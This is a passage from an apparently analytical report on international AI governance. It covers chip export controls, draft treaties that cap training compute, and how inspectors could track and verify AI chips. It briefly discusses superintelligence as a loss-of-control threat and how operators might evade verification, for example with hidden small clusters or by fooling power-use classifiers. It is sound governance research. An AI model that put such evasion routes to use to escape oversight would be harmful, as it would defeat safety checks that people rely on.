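Poorer countries have little say in these groups. India, El Salvador and Kazakhstan have joined Pax Silica, but others had already written its text. Hosting its projects can also be unpopular. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reported mass protests in the Philippines against a proposed technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. The United States responds that members gain investment and access to AI. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, Pax Silica has no fund that its poorer members help to run.

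Smuggling is a more direct failure. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's computing power. Even TSMC does not always know where its products end up. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a component from TSMC, which was not allowed to supply Huawei. TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that had ordered a matching part, though Sophgo denied any business with Huawei. A wider group could help, because smuggled chips often pass through third countries, and the San Francisco signers include trading hubs such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But they would have to check what happens to chips after import, which the declaration does not require.

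Critics also argue that the controls push China to build its own industry. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, makes this case by citing a June Associated Press report that the controls had sped up the growth of Chinese chipmakers and weakened Nvidia's position in China. Defenders can reply that China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and that Huawei's output of AI computing power in 2026 was still less than 4% of Nvidia's. Both sides may be right, because controls on chips give Chinese companies a guaranteed home market while controls on chipmaking machines limit how much they can make for it. The balance will move in China's favour if its factories learn to do without ASML's machines, which would also weaken any future chip treaty that relied on the same bottlenecks.

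China's foreign ministry responded to the San Francisco Declaration by calling AI a common asset of humanity and objecting to drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive blocs. A newspaper article added that forcing China out of supply chains would raise costs and deprive foreign companies of a large market. The article is less convincing when it treats the declaration as both feeble and a serious threat to cooperation. China's own rare earth licences also weaken the complaint that others use supply chains as weapons. When Pax Silica began, LatestLY quoted the American position that it was "not about isolating others". The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes it more plainly as a coalition to compete with China.

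### From a suppliers' group to a convention

Unlike a convention, which restricts what countries do, a group aimed at a rival restricts who can buy. Under the American controls, a Chinese company can't qualify to buy the best chips by reporting its training runs or letting inspectors into its data centres. It therefore has a reason to smuggle chips and to buy from Huawei, but no reason to accept inspection. The San Francisco signers call themselves "aligned partners", a political criterion that China couldn't meet by changing how it trains AI.

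The Nuclear Suppliers Group works differently. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began the London meetings that became the group. The superpowers cooperated there for the same reason as on the NPT. Since 1992 the general rule has been to supply a country without nuclear weapons only if the IAEA inspects all its nuclear material, although the group later exempted India. Buyers know what is required of them, and an outside agency checks whether they comply. China joined the group in 2004.

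Pax Silica could move in that direction if its members published conditions for buying large numbers of chips and applied them to every country. The conditions might include reporting large training runs and allowing checks on where the chips are. The members would have to accept the same checks at home, since China probably wouldn't agree to inspections if American companies were exempt. Someone other than the State Department would also need to judge compliance.

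Countries that CoCom had targeted joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, within a few years, so a group formed against rivals can give way to one that includes them. But Wassenaar's members admitted Russia under a consensus rule, which meant it could later block changes to the control lists. A chip convention that admitted China would need a way to update its limits by majority vote, as the Montreal Protocol does with its adjustments, and the United States would have to accept the same rule.

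The United States also wants to slow China's military, which a safety inspection would not address, so it might keep separate controls for that purpose. The Australia Group, which chemical-exporting countries formed in 1985 after Iraq's gas attacks, kept its export controls when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Iran and other members of the convention have complained ever since that they should not face these controls on top of the convention's rules. China would probably complain too, and more effectively, because it could refuse to join an AI convention. Still, American policy has been more flexible than a blockade. When President Trump agreed to allow H200 sales to China, he asked for 25% of the proceeds. He could have set other conditions, such as reports on what the buyers trained.

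## Draft treaties that would limit AI training by controlling chips

A chip convention that included both the United States and China would need rules on what members could do with their chips. Researchers and campaigners have drafted such rules, but governments have not. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. It has 15 articles, with a commentary on each. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI.

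The book argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. The agreement would keep developers well short of superintelligence, possibly for decades, while researchers work out how to make it safe.

### Which training runs would be illegal

Under Article I, members promise not to build superintelligence and to stop anyone in their territory from building it. They also promise to prevent work that "materially" advances toward it, because nobody knows how much more progress superintelligence would take. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog.

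Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so Article IV sets limits on compute:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance and shows its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
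| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, apart from special exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban, apart from special exemptions |

Training runs in the middle band may use only methods on an approved list. The exemptions could cover uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. If a developer breaks the limits without permission, the agreement presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose.

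The ban would apply to training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than frontier models used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by the middle of that year. Companies could keep running those models but could not train larger successors. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities than its training compute, but they chose compute for the same reason as Belfield.

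### How far 16 chips would get

A country must declare any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many. Suppose each chip does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation:

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 156 million seconds, or about five years

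The owner of an undeclared cluster could therefore reach the reporting threshold in under three weeks, but would need years to reach the threshold for the ban. Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.

A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, so the agreement requires continuous monitoring.

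Someone could also spread a training run over several small clusters. Ten clusters of 16 chips would reach the threshold for banned training in only six months if linking them didn't slow them much. The agreement treats chips that work together as one cluster, even if they are in different buildings, but inspectors would first have to discover that the chips were connected.

### Gathering the chips and tracking new ones

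Article V gives each country 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared sites and register them. Countries must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

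The 120-day deadline conflicts with the plan for finding the chips. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They expect finding the smallest clusters to take up to two years. Many countries would therefore miss the legal deadline even if they were trying to comply.

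Article VI covers production. Monitors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the United States and China. This is because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

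Article VII requires checks on what the chips at declared sites are doing. If monitors can't rule out forbidden training, the operator must switch the chips off.

### Limits on research

To stop better algorithms from undermining the compute cap, Article VIII would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. An international office would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

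To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But a small team trying a new approach on ordinary computers would be hard to find, and Scher called verifying the research ban a weak point of the plan.

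### Who would run the agreement

The executive council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could add others. It could act only when all its members agreed. A technical body under a director-general would run the monitoring. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately tighten a compute limit for up to 30 days. Either the United States or China could veto the technical body's decisions. The council could amend the agreement without a vote by the agreement's other members.

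The earlier version spread power more widely. Its council had 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected countries, and it decided most questions by majority. The newer design reflects who controls the technology, and two governments can change a limit faster than 15 can. But it gives other countries little reason to regard the rules as their own.

Consensus also weakens the inspections. Any member may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, and the host must open the site within 24 hours if the council approves. But the United States and China could each block inspections of their own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a challenge inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies, and the technical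 body would pass all its information to both countries. The agreement also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

If a country or company seems to be heading for superintelligence, members would normally start with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, Article XII authorises "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. A member could act without the council's permission, but would have to publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The council would review the action afterwards, though the United States and China could each veto any finding against itself.

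A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This requirement is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a government determined to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters.

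### A simpler cap and a conditional pause

The main ideas go back to 2023, when an open letter asked governments for an AI treaty. Its signers wanted compute limits that would fall as algorithms improved, a joint laboratory for AI safety, a commission to monitor compliance, and shared access to safe models so that countries would have less reason to race.

Miotti's compute cap, described earlier, was published in the same year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, lists Akash Wasil as co-author of the cap proposal. The proposal has the same upper limit as the MIRI draft, but it also bans possessing and using any system above that limit. Companies would have to switch off many existing models that the MIRI draft lets them keep running.

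The compute cap in Miotti's draft could take effect easily but would be hard to enforce. It would start 60 days after the second country ratified it, even if neither country made chips or trained large models. Members would rely on self-reporting and promise only to negotiate an inspection agency later. They would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. Miotti's draft measures FLOP in 32-bit arithmetic, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit as its standard, so the same numerical limit could restrict training differently under the two texts.

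Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which governments would have to pause a model's development only if government AI safety institutes found its risks unacceptable. Developers above a compute threshold would always have to accept audits of their models, security and management. The institutes would set the threshold and test models during training, with access to their inner workings, and accredited private firms could do the other audits. Cloud companies would check their customers' identities and report how much compute those customers used.

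| | MIRI draft | Compute cap | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight begins | 10²² FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | Level chosen by safety institutes |
| Ban begins | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | When institutes find unacceptable risk |
| Existing large models | May keep running | Banned above the limit | Not banned in advance |
| Main decision-makers | United States and China | Members, then a future agency | Network of safety institutes |
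| Notice for leaving | 12 months | 6 months | Not specified |

The conditional treaty should be easier to sign, because a government that doubts the danger could accept audits and expect never to face a pause. But the treaty depends on tests that don't yet work well enough. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe. A model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon, so governments could disagree about what a worrying score meant. The treaty also doesn't specify what happens if the American and Chinese institutes reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

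As one remedy, Scholefield and colleagues adopt the researcher Luca Righetti's idea of designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers. For example, a randomised trial could measure whether AI helps non-experts with the steps of making a biological weapon. Governments could agree in advance which result would trigger a pause. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show that a model is safe, as other high-risk industries must, though both accept that nobody can yet do this fully.

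### Better algorithms make a fixed limit obsolete

Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could train it without telling anyone.

The decline may be much faster. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to catch up with an existing model might fall 60-fold in a year. The same hundredfold drop would then take less than 14 months. Miotti's annual review in Geneva would be too slow at that rate. Even revising thresholds every couple of months, a suggestion that Scholefield and colleagues quote, might not be enough.

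The MIRI draft addresses this objection with its research ban and its emergency power to lower limits. The estimates reflect heavy company spending on better algorithms, and progress would surely slow if publishing or funding such work became a crime, though nobody knows by how much. Sudden jumps are also possible. Scher and colleagues cite another estimate, which found that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

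Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which a limit on training doesn't cover. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft could become inadequate if this method kept improving. They wrote it when existing models did not seem dangerous to run, so a government that adopted it now might need to add limits on running models.

Proposals differ widely on where to set the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify a ban. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. A lower limit leaves a larger margin for algorithmic progress but makes more ordinary work illegal.

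Growth in hardware also makes a pause harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two rival countries. As the stock of compute grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier at which development was paused, so its rival has less time to respond. In one example, the agreement could last 18.9 months. Verified safety research by both sides extended this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extended it to 31.8 months. These figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism would affect any pause that let chip stocks grow. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by letting the council limit annual chip production.

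### A ban would give up benefits

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. People could still use existing models, and developers could build narrow systems for medicine or transport, but not the next generation of general models, which might have helped with the same problems.

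The economic stakes are far larger than for ozone. Scher estimated in the talk that Nvidia's shares were worth $4 trillion, while the CFC market was worth about $10 billion around the time of the Montreal Protocol. The comparison mixes share value with sales, but Nvidia's annual sales alone are several times the CFC figure.

Whether the sacrifice is worth it depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a pause would reduce the risk. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against far smaller dangers. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task. Most respondents put the chance lower. Even someone who accepts the 10% figure might prefer a shorter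 pause, and Scher and colleagues agree that five years could reduce the risk substantially.

Some AI companies hope to use AI itself to solve the safety problem, which would make a long halt unnecessary. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve it, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with the work. They also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to police its use as well as the training of new models. Under the conditional treaty, countries would accept more of this risk to keep AI's benefits until a test indicates danger.

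### Research limits threaten free inquiry

Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think a cap on chips would fail without such restrictions. They cite several precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference in California agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA.

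Neither precedent fits AI well. The Asilomar rules were voluntary and came from the scientists themselves. The nuclear secrecy rule has an uncertain legal basis because the American government dropped its main court case before the Supreme Court could rule. That case was against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. AI methods are also already public. A better way to train a medical model may improve a general one too, so permitted work would be much harder to separate from forbidden work than it is for bomb designs.

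Monitoring scientists' jobs and interviewing them about their ideas could also help an authoritarian government control them. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would be the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled it might hold unmatched power. They suggest limiting officials' authority and making the monitoring transparent. Those safeguards would be weakest in countries without independent courts, where people would need them most.

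### Enforcement could lead to war

Members would agree not to treat protective actions as aggression, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. If its data centres were attacked, it could retaliate, and it might have nuclear weapons. The agreement relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments reject the argument that the article permits a strike against a danger that has not yet appeared.

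Scher and colleagues argue that countries would consider force in such a crisis whether or not a treaty mentioned it. Stating the consequences clearly should deter violations, and written rules could limit the scale of any attack. Abecassis, a member of the MIRI team, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition and points to former enemies who united against an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only if governments see superintelligence as such a threat. A country that expects to control superintelligence safely would see the agreement as an attempt by rivals to keep it weak.

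The text cites cyberattacks and air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents. The strikes are a poor precedent for a system that depends on inspection, because Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Force might work against a small country with one large data centre. Using it against Russia, or against the United States or China if either had left the agreement, would risk the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

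### Who supports these texts

Support comes mainly from campaign groups and from researchers worried about losing control of AI. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Signing did not commit them to the MIRI draft's chip rules or its use of force.

Some legislators have taken up the general aim. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in early September on bills in the United States and Britain. Later that month, two American progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, proposed their own ban. The proposal came amid industry and government calls for a pause, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Their bill would make the ban permanent and create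 a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). National bans would not bind other countries, but they could give a government a position to take into treaty talks.

No government had adopted any of the three texts by December 2026. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described international proposals on compute as conceptual or in early negotiation, and as dependent on technical tools that were not ready. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist.

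The United States and China, the two governments whose participation matters most, have given little sign of accepting such limits. The United States told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralised international control of AI. A MIRI memo updated in October 2026 collects Chinese statements to show that China is willing to engage on global AI governance, but agreeing to discuss governance is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to stop training large models. A reader commenting on Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, which announced the conditional treaty, doubted that leading countries would give up their advantage and compared the problem to getting large polluters to cut carbon emissions.

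Other opponents reject the premise that AI threatens human survival, as Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long done. Someone who agrees with LeCun has no reason to accept a halt, even if it could be verified well. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that many people will support strict rules only after AI has caused visible harm, so they want companies to report incidents now.

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual approach. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. They would then share confidential information about their most important AI systems each year and give notice of very large training runs. Limits on training would follow only after these steps. Both governments could take the early steps without agreeing that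 superintelligence would kill everyone, and exchanging information would show whether either was willing to let the other check its claims.

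## How inspectors could count AI chips and check their use

Any treaty that limits AI training would need a way for its parties to verify that the others comply. Inspectors would have to find out where AI chips are and what they are being used for. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a verifier has to establish that declared work is what its owner says it is, that known data centres have no unexplained computing time, and that nobody has a hidden data centre large enough to break the rules.

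### Following chips from the factory

A count would start with production records. Because TSMC joins the processors to their memory, inspectors could compare its output with the memory makers' deliveries. If a chip uses eight stacks of memory and the memory makers report shipping 8 million stacks for it, TSMC should have finished about a million chips, minus those that failed in production. The companies already keep these records, so the check would be cheap, but it would reveal their customers and failure rates.

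Chip makers also give most AI chips a serial number. A serial number alone doesn't prove that a chip is genuine, so a stronger design stores a secret cryptographic key inside the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the register. A separate security chip that can do this costs less than a dollar, but building the function into the AI chip is safer.

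Sales reports show who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips sold from company earnings, analysts' figures and press reports. For most of its estimates, the top of the likely range is about twice the bottom. Ownership is harder to establish. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

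Sales figures also include chips that have not yet been installed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that a vendor may record a sale when the chips reach a server assembler, weeks or months before a data centre switches them on. Its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. A treaty body with the legal power to see invoices would count chips much more accurately than researchers using public information, but it would still have to track them between sale and installation.

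Customs records offer a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators can use this mismatch to decide where to look, but it does not prove smuggling, because countries sometimes classify the same shipment differently.

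### Two proposed registers

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, proposed an International Compute Governance Consortium in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, an article for Italy's presidency of the G7 (a group of large industrial democracies). The G7 would help found the consortium, but any country could join and the members would run it together. CFG wants China to take part.

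The consortium would keep a Global Compute Registry. Owners of large clusters in member countries would report each cluster's location, computing power, and any change of ownership. They would also verify their customers' identities and report what type of work the customers do. The consortium would publish an annual report on the world's computing power and use the information to write standards. It might later lead to a body that controls access to compute. The plan relies on owners' reports and does not provide for inspectors.

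The other proposal is an international non-profit body called OHGOOD, the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) OHGOOD would track individual chips instead of clusters. The manufacturer would register each chip when it was made, and the buyer and seller would both confirm any sale within about seven days. Owners would also record chips that were rented, lost or destroyed. OHGOOD could stop tracking a chip sold to a low-risk owner, such as a video game player, but would audit shops that sold many such chips.

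OHGOOD could work without a treaty by taking a deposit from manufacturers, for example 5% of a chip's price. Whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly payments, provided the register was correct. On an H100 at its 2022 price of $34,000, the deposit would be $1,700 and each payment $340. That might persuade an honest company to keep its paperwork up to date, but it is too little to deter a smuggler.

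A register of individual chips would be more useful for a treaty than a register of large clusters because it could reveal that 500 chips had disappeared between a factory and a data centre. A register of clusters would not list chips that never reached a data centre. However, OHGOOD would make its information public by default, and few governments would agree to publish where their military's chips are. Governments would more readily accept sharing the information only with the treaty's members.

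### Confirming where the chips are

A register shows where a chip should be. One way to confirm it remotely is to time a message. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and replies. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second. If a server sends a chip a message and gets the reply 10 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km away. Repeating the test from servers in several countries can narrow the area. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may have caused the delay.

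Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that this method requires no visit and may reveal only a chip's general location. The method's security depends on the chip's secret key. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on the method.

The United States may soon require location checks on exported chips. Congress has been considering including the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill. A committee version from March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the requirement. The department could choose timed signals or "periodic on-site audits", which could be announced in advance.

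The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is right, the remaining obstacles to a basic check are mostly commercial and political. A treaty would need a stronger check that works against governments as well as smugglers.

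Physical inspections need no new technology. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras to show whether any are removed. They could examine a random sample rather than every chip. If 1% of the chips on a site's list were missing, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). About the same sample size would work for a list of 10,000 chips or 10 million.

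Sampling can't find chips that nobody listed. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site would take about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for checking compliance with a treaty that sets a high limit.

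Public evidence has not yet shown where most AI chips are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking only for large sites. It can sometimes learn a lot about a single site, even in China. In November 2026 it estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to link many small sites into one training run.

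### What a 1% error would mean

Like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep, a chip register would never balance perfectly. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose the world has 5 million H100-equivalents and the records err by 1%. Then 50,000 are unaccounted for. If each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second (an H100 at about 40% of its rated speed), together they do:

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

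10²⁶ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

The real stock is at least twice as large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were already running. (The number of individual chips was also about 20 million, but only by coincidence, since some chips are much faster than an H100 and others slower.)

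| Stock of H100-equivalents | 1% of it | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million (the example) | 50,000 | 58 days |
| 12 million (low estimate of chips running at the end of 2025) | 120,000 | 24 days |
| 20 million (chips sold by the end of 2025) | 200,000 | 14 days |
| 60 million (if the stock tripled in 2026, as it did in 2025) | 600,000 | 5 days |

The largest training runs now use well over 10²⁶ FLOP. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any model, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The missing 200,000 chips would take about 136 days to do that much computation.

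These times are for the worst case, in which one organisation has all the missing chips and can make them work together. In practice, many of the missing chips would turn out to be broken, still in transit or the result of typing errors, so inspectors would have to investigate a gap in the count before treating it as a violation.

For a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP to take at least a year in this example, no more than about 7,900 H100-equivalents could be missing from the register, or one in 2,500 of the 20 million. Public estimates are far less accurate than this. A register that followed each chip from the factory might be accurate enough, but only for chips made after it opened. Those chips would soon provide most of the world's computing power.

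### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure things like electricity use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a treaty would still work if one layer failed. Their scheme covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover the 16-chip clusters that the MIRI draft would have countries declare.

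The table lists the main methods, including on-site inspection. Few cost estimates have been published, and the text below works out estimates for recomputing and for inspectors.

| Method | Readiness | Time and money | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | Basic versions exist; treaty-grade ones need research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Potentially everything the chip does |
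| Monitoring network traffic | Needs research and new devices | Under 2 years to design and test one version | Data passing between chips, including parts of a model |
| Recomputing samples | Needs research and a data centre both sides trust | About $34 million in chips to recheck 1% of a large site's work | Code, training data and model weights |
| Inspectors on site | Possible now | About $2 million a year per site | Equipment, layout and anything visible to a visitor |
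| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready | Little equipment, but strong legal protection | Whatever staff know |
| National intelligence | In use now | Agencies' existing budgets | Whatever agencies collect, and their own sources |

**On-chip security features** could record how much calculation a chip does and what program it runs. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes them as too weak to rely on against a determined opponent. One proposed replacement is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would use under 1% of an H100's total. The blocks would deduct each calculation from a licensed allowance, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out.

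Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter, so the checks that a treaty most needs are the least mature. If development began in January 2027, the times in the table imply that enough chips would have meters sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

**Monitoring network traffic** works because chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange results. A device on the cables can compare this traffic with the work the operator has declared. In a related design, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, a secure processor beside the AI chip can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. Scher and Thiergart think one version could be ready to fit to existing chips in less than two years. That would avoid waiting years for new chips to spread, but their estimate covers only design and testing, and fitting millions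 of devices would take additional time.

A simpler option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors might let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending little data, but could not contribute efficiently to a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart say this would need only small changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. Because the inspectors would never see the operator's code, this may be the best early compromise between secrecy and control.

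Inspectors can check whether a developer has described a training run truthfully by **recomputing samples** of it. The developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors choose an interval at random, repeat the training from the earlier copy and compare the result with the later one. The two can differ slightly even when the developer is honest, because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so the test needs an agreed tolerance.

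To repeat 1% of the work of a site with 100,000 chips at the same pace, inspectors need about 1,000 chips of the same kind. At $34,000 each, these would cost $34 million, not counting the building and electricity. Both sides would also have to trust the data centre where inspectors repeat the work, and no such data centre exists yet.

The inspectors must then check that the declared jobs account for all of the site's computing time. Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days. At 40% utilisation, it can do about 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the operator declares jobs that add up to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 6 × 10²³ is unexplained, which is below the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. But if the chips ran at 45%, the unexplained amount would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴, well above the threshold. Electricity sensors could improve the estimate, but researchers still have to work out how to estimate computation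 from power use accurately enough.

Inspectors could also try to detect AI training with software that analyses a site's power use and network activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time in tests with ten types of model and a cooperative operator. At that rate, they would misclassify about 500 of 10,000 jobs at a data centre. Nobody has systematically tested the method on an operator who is trying to mislead the classifiers.

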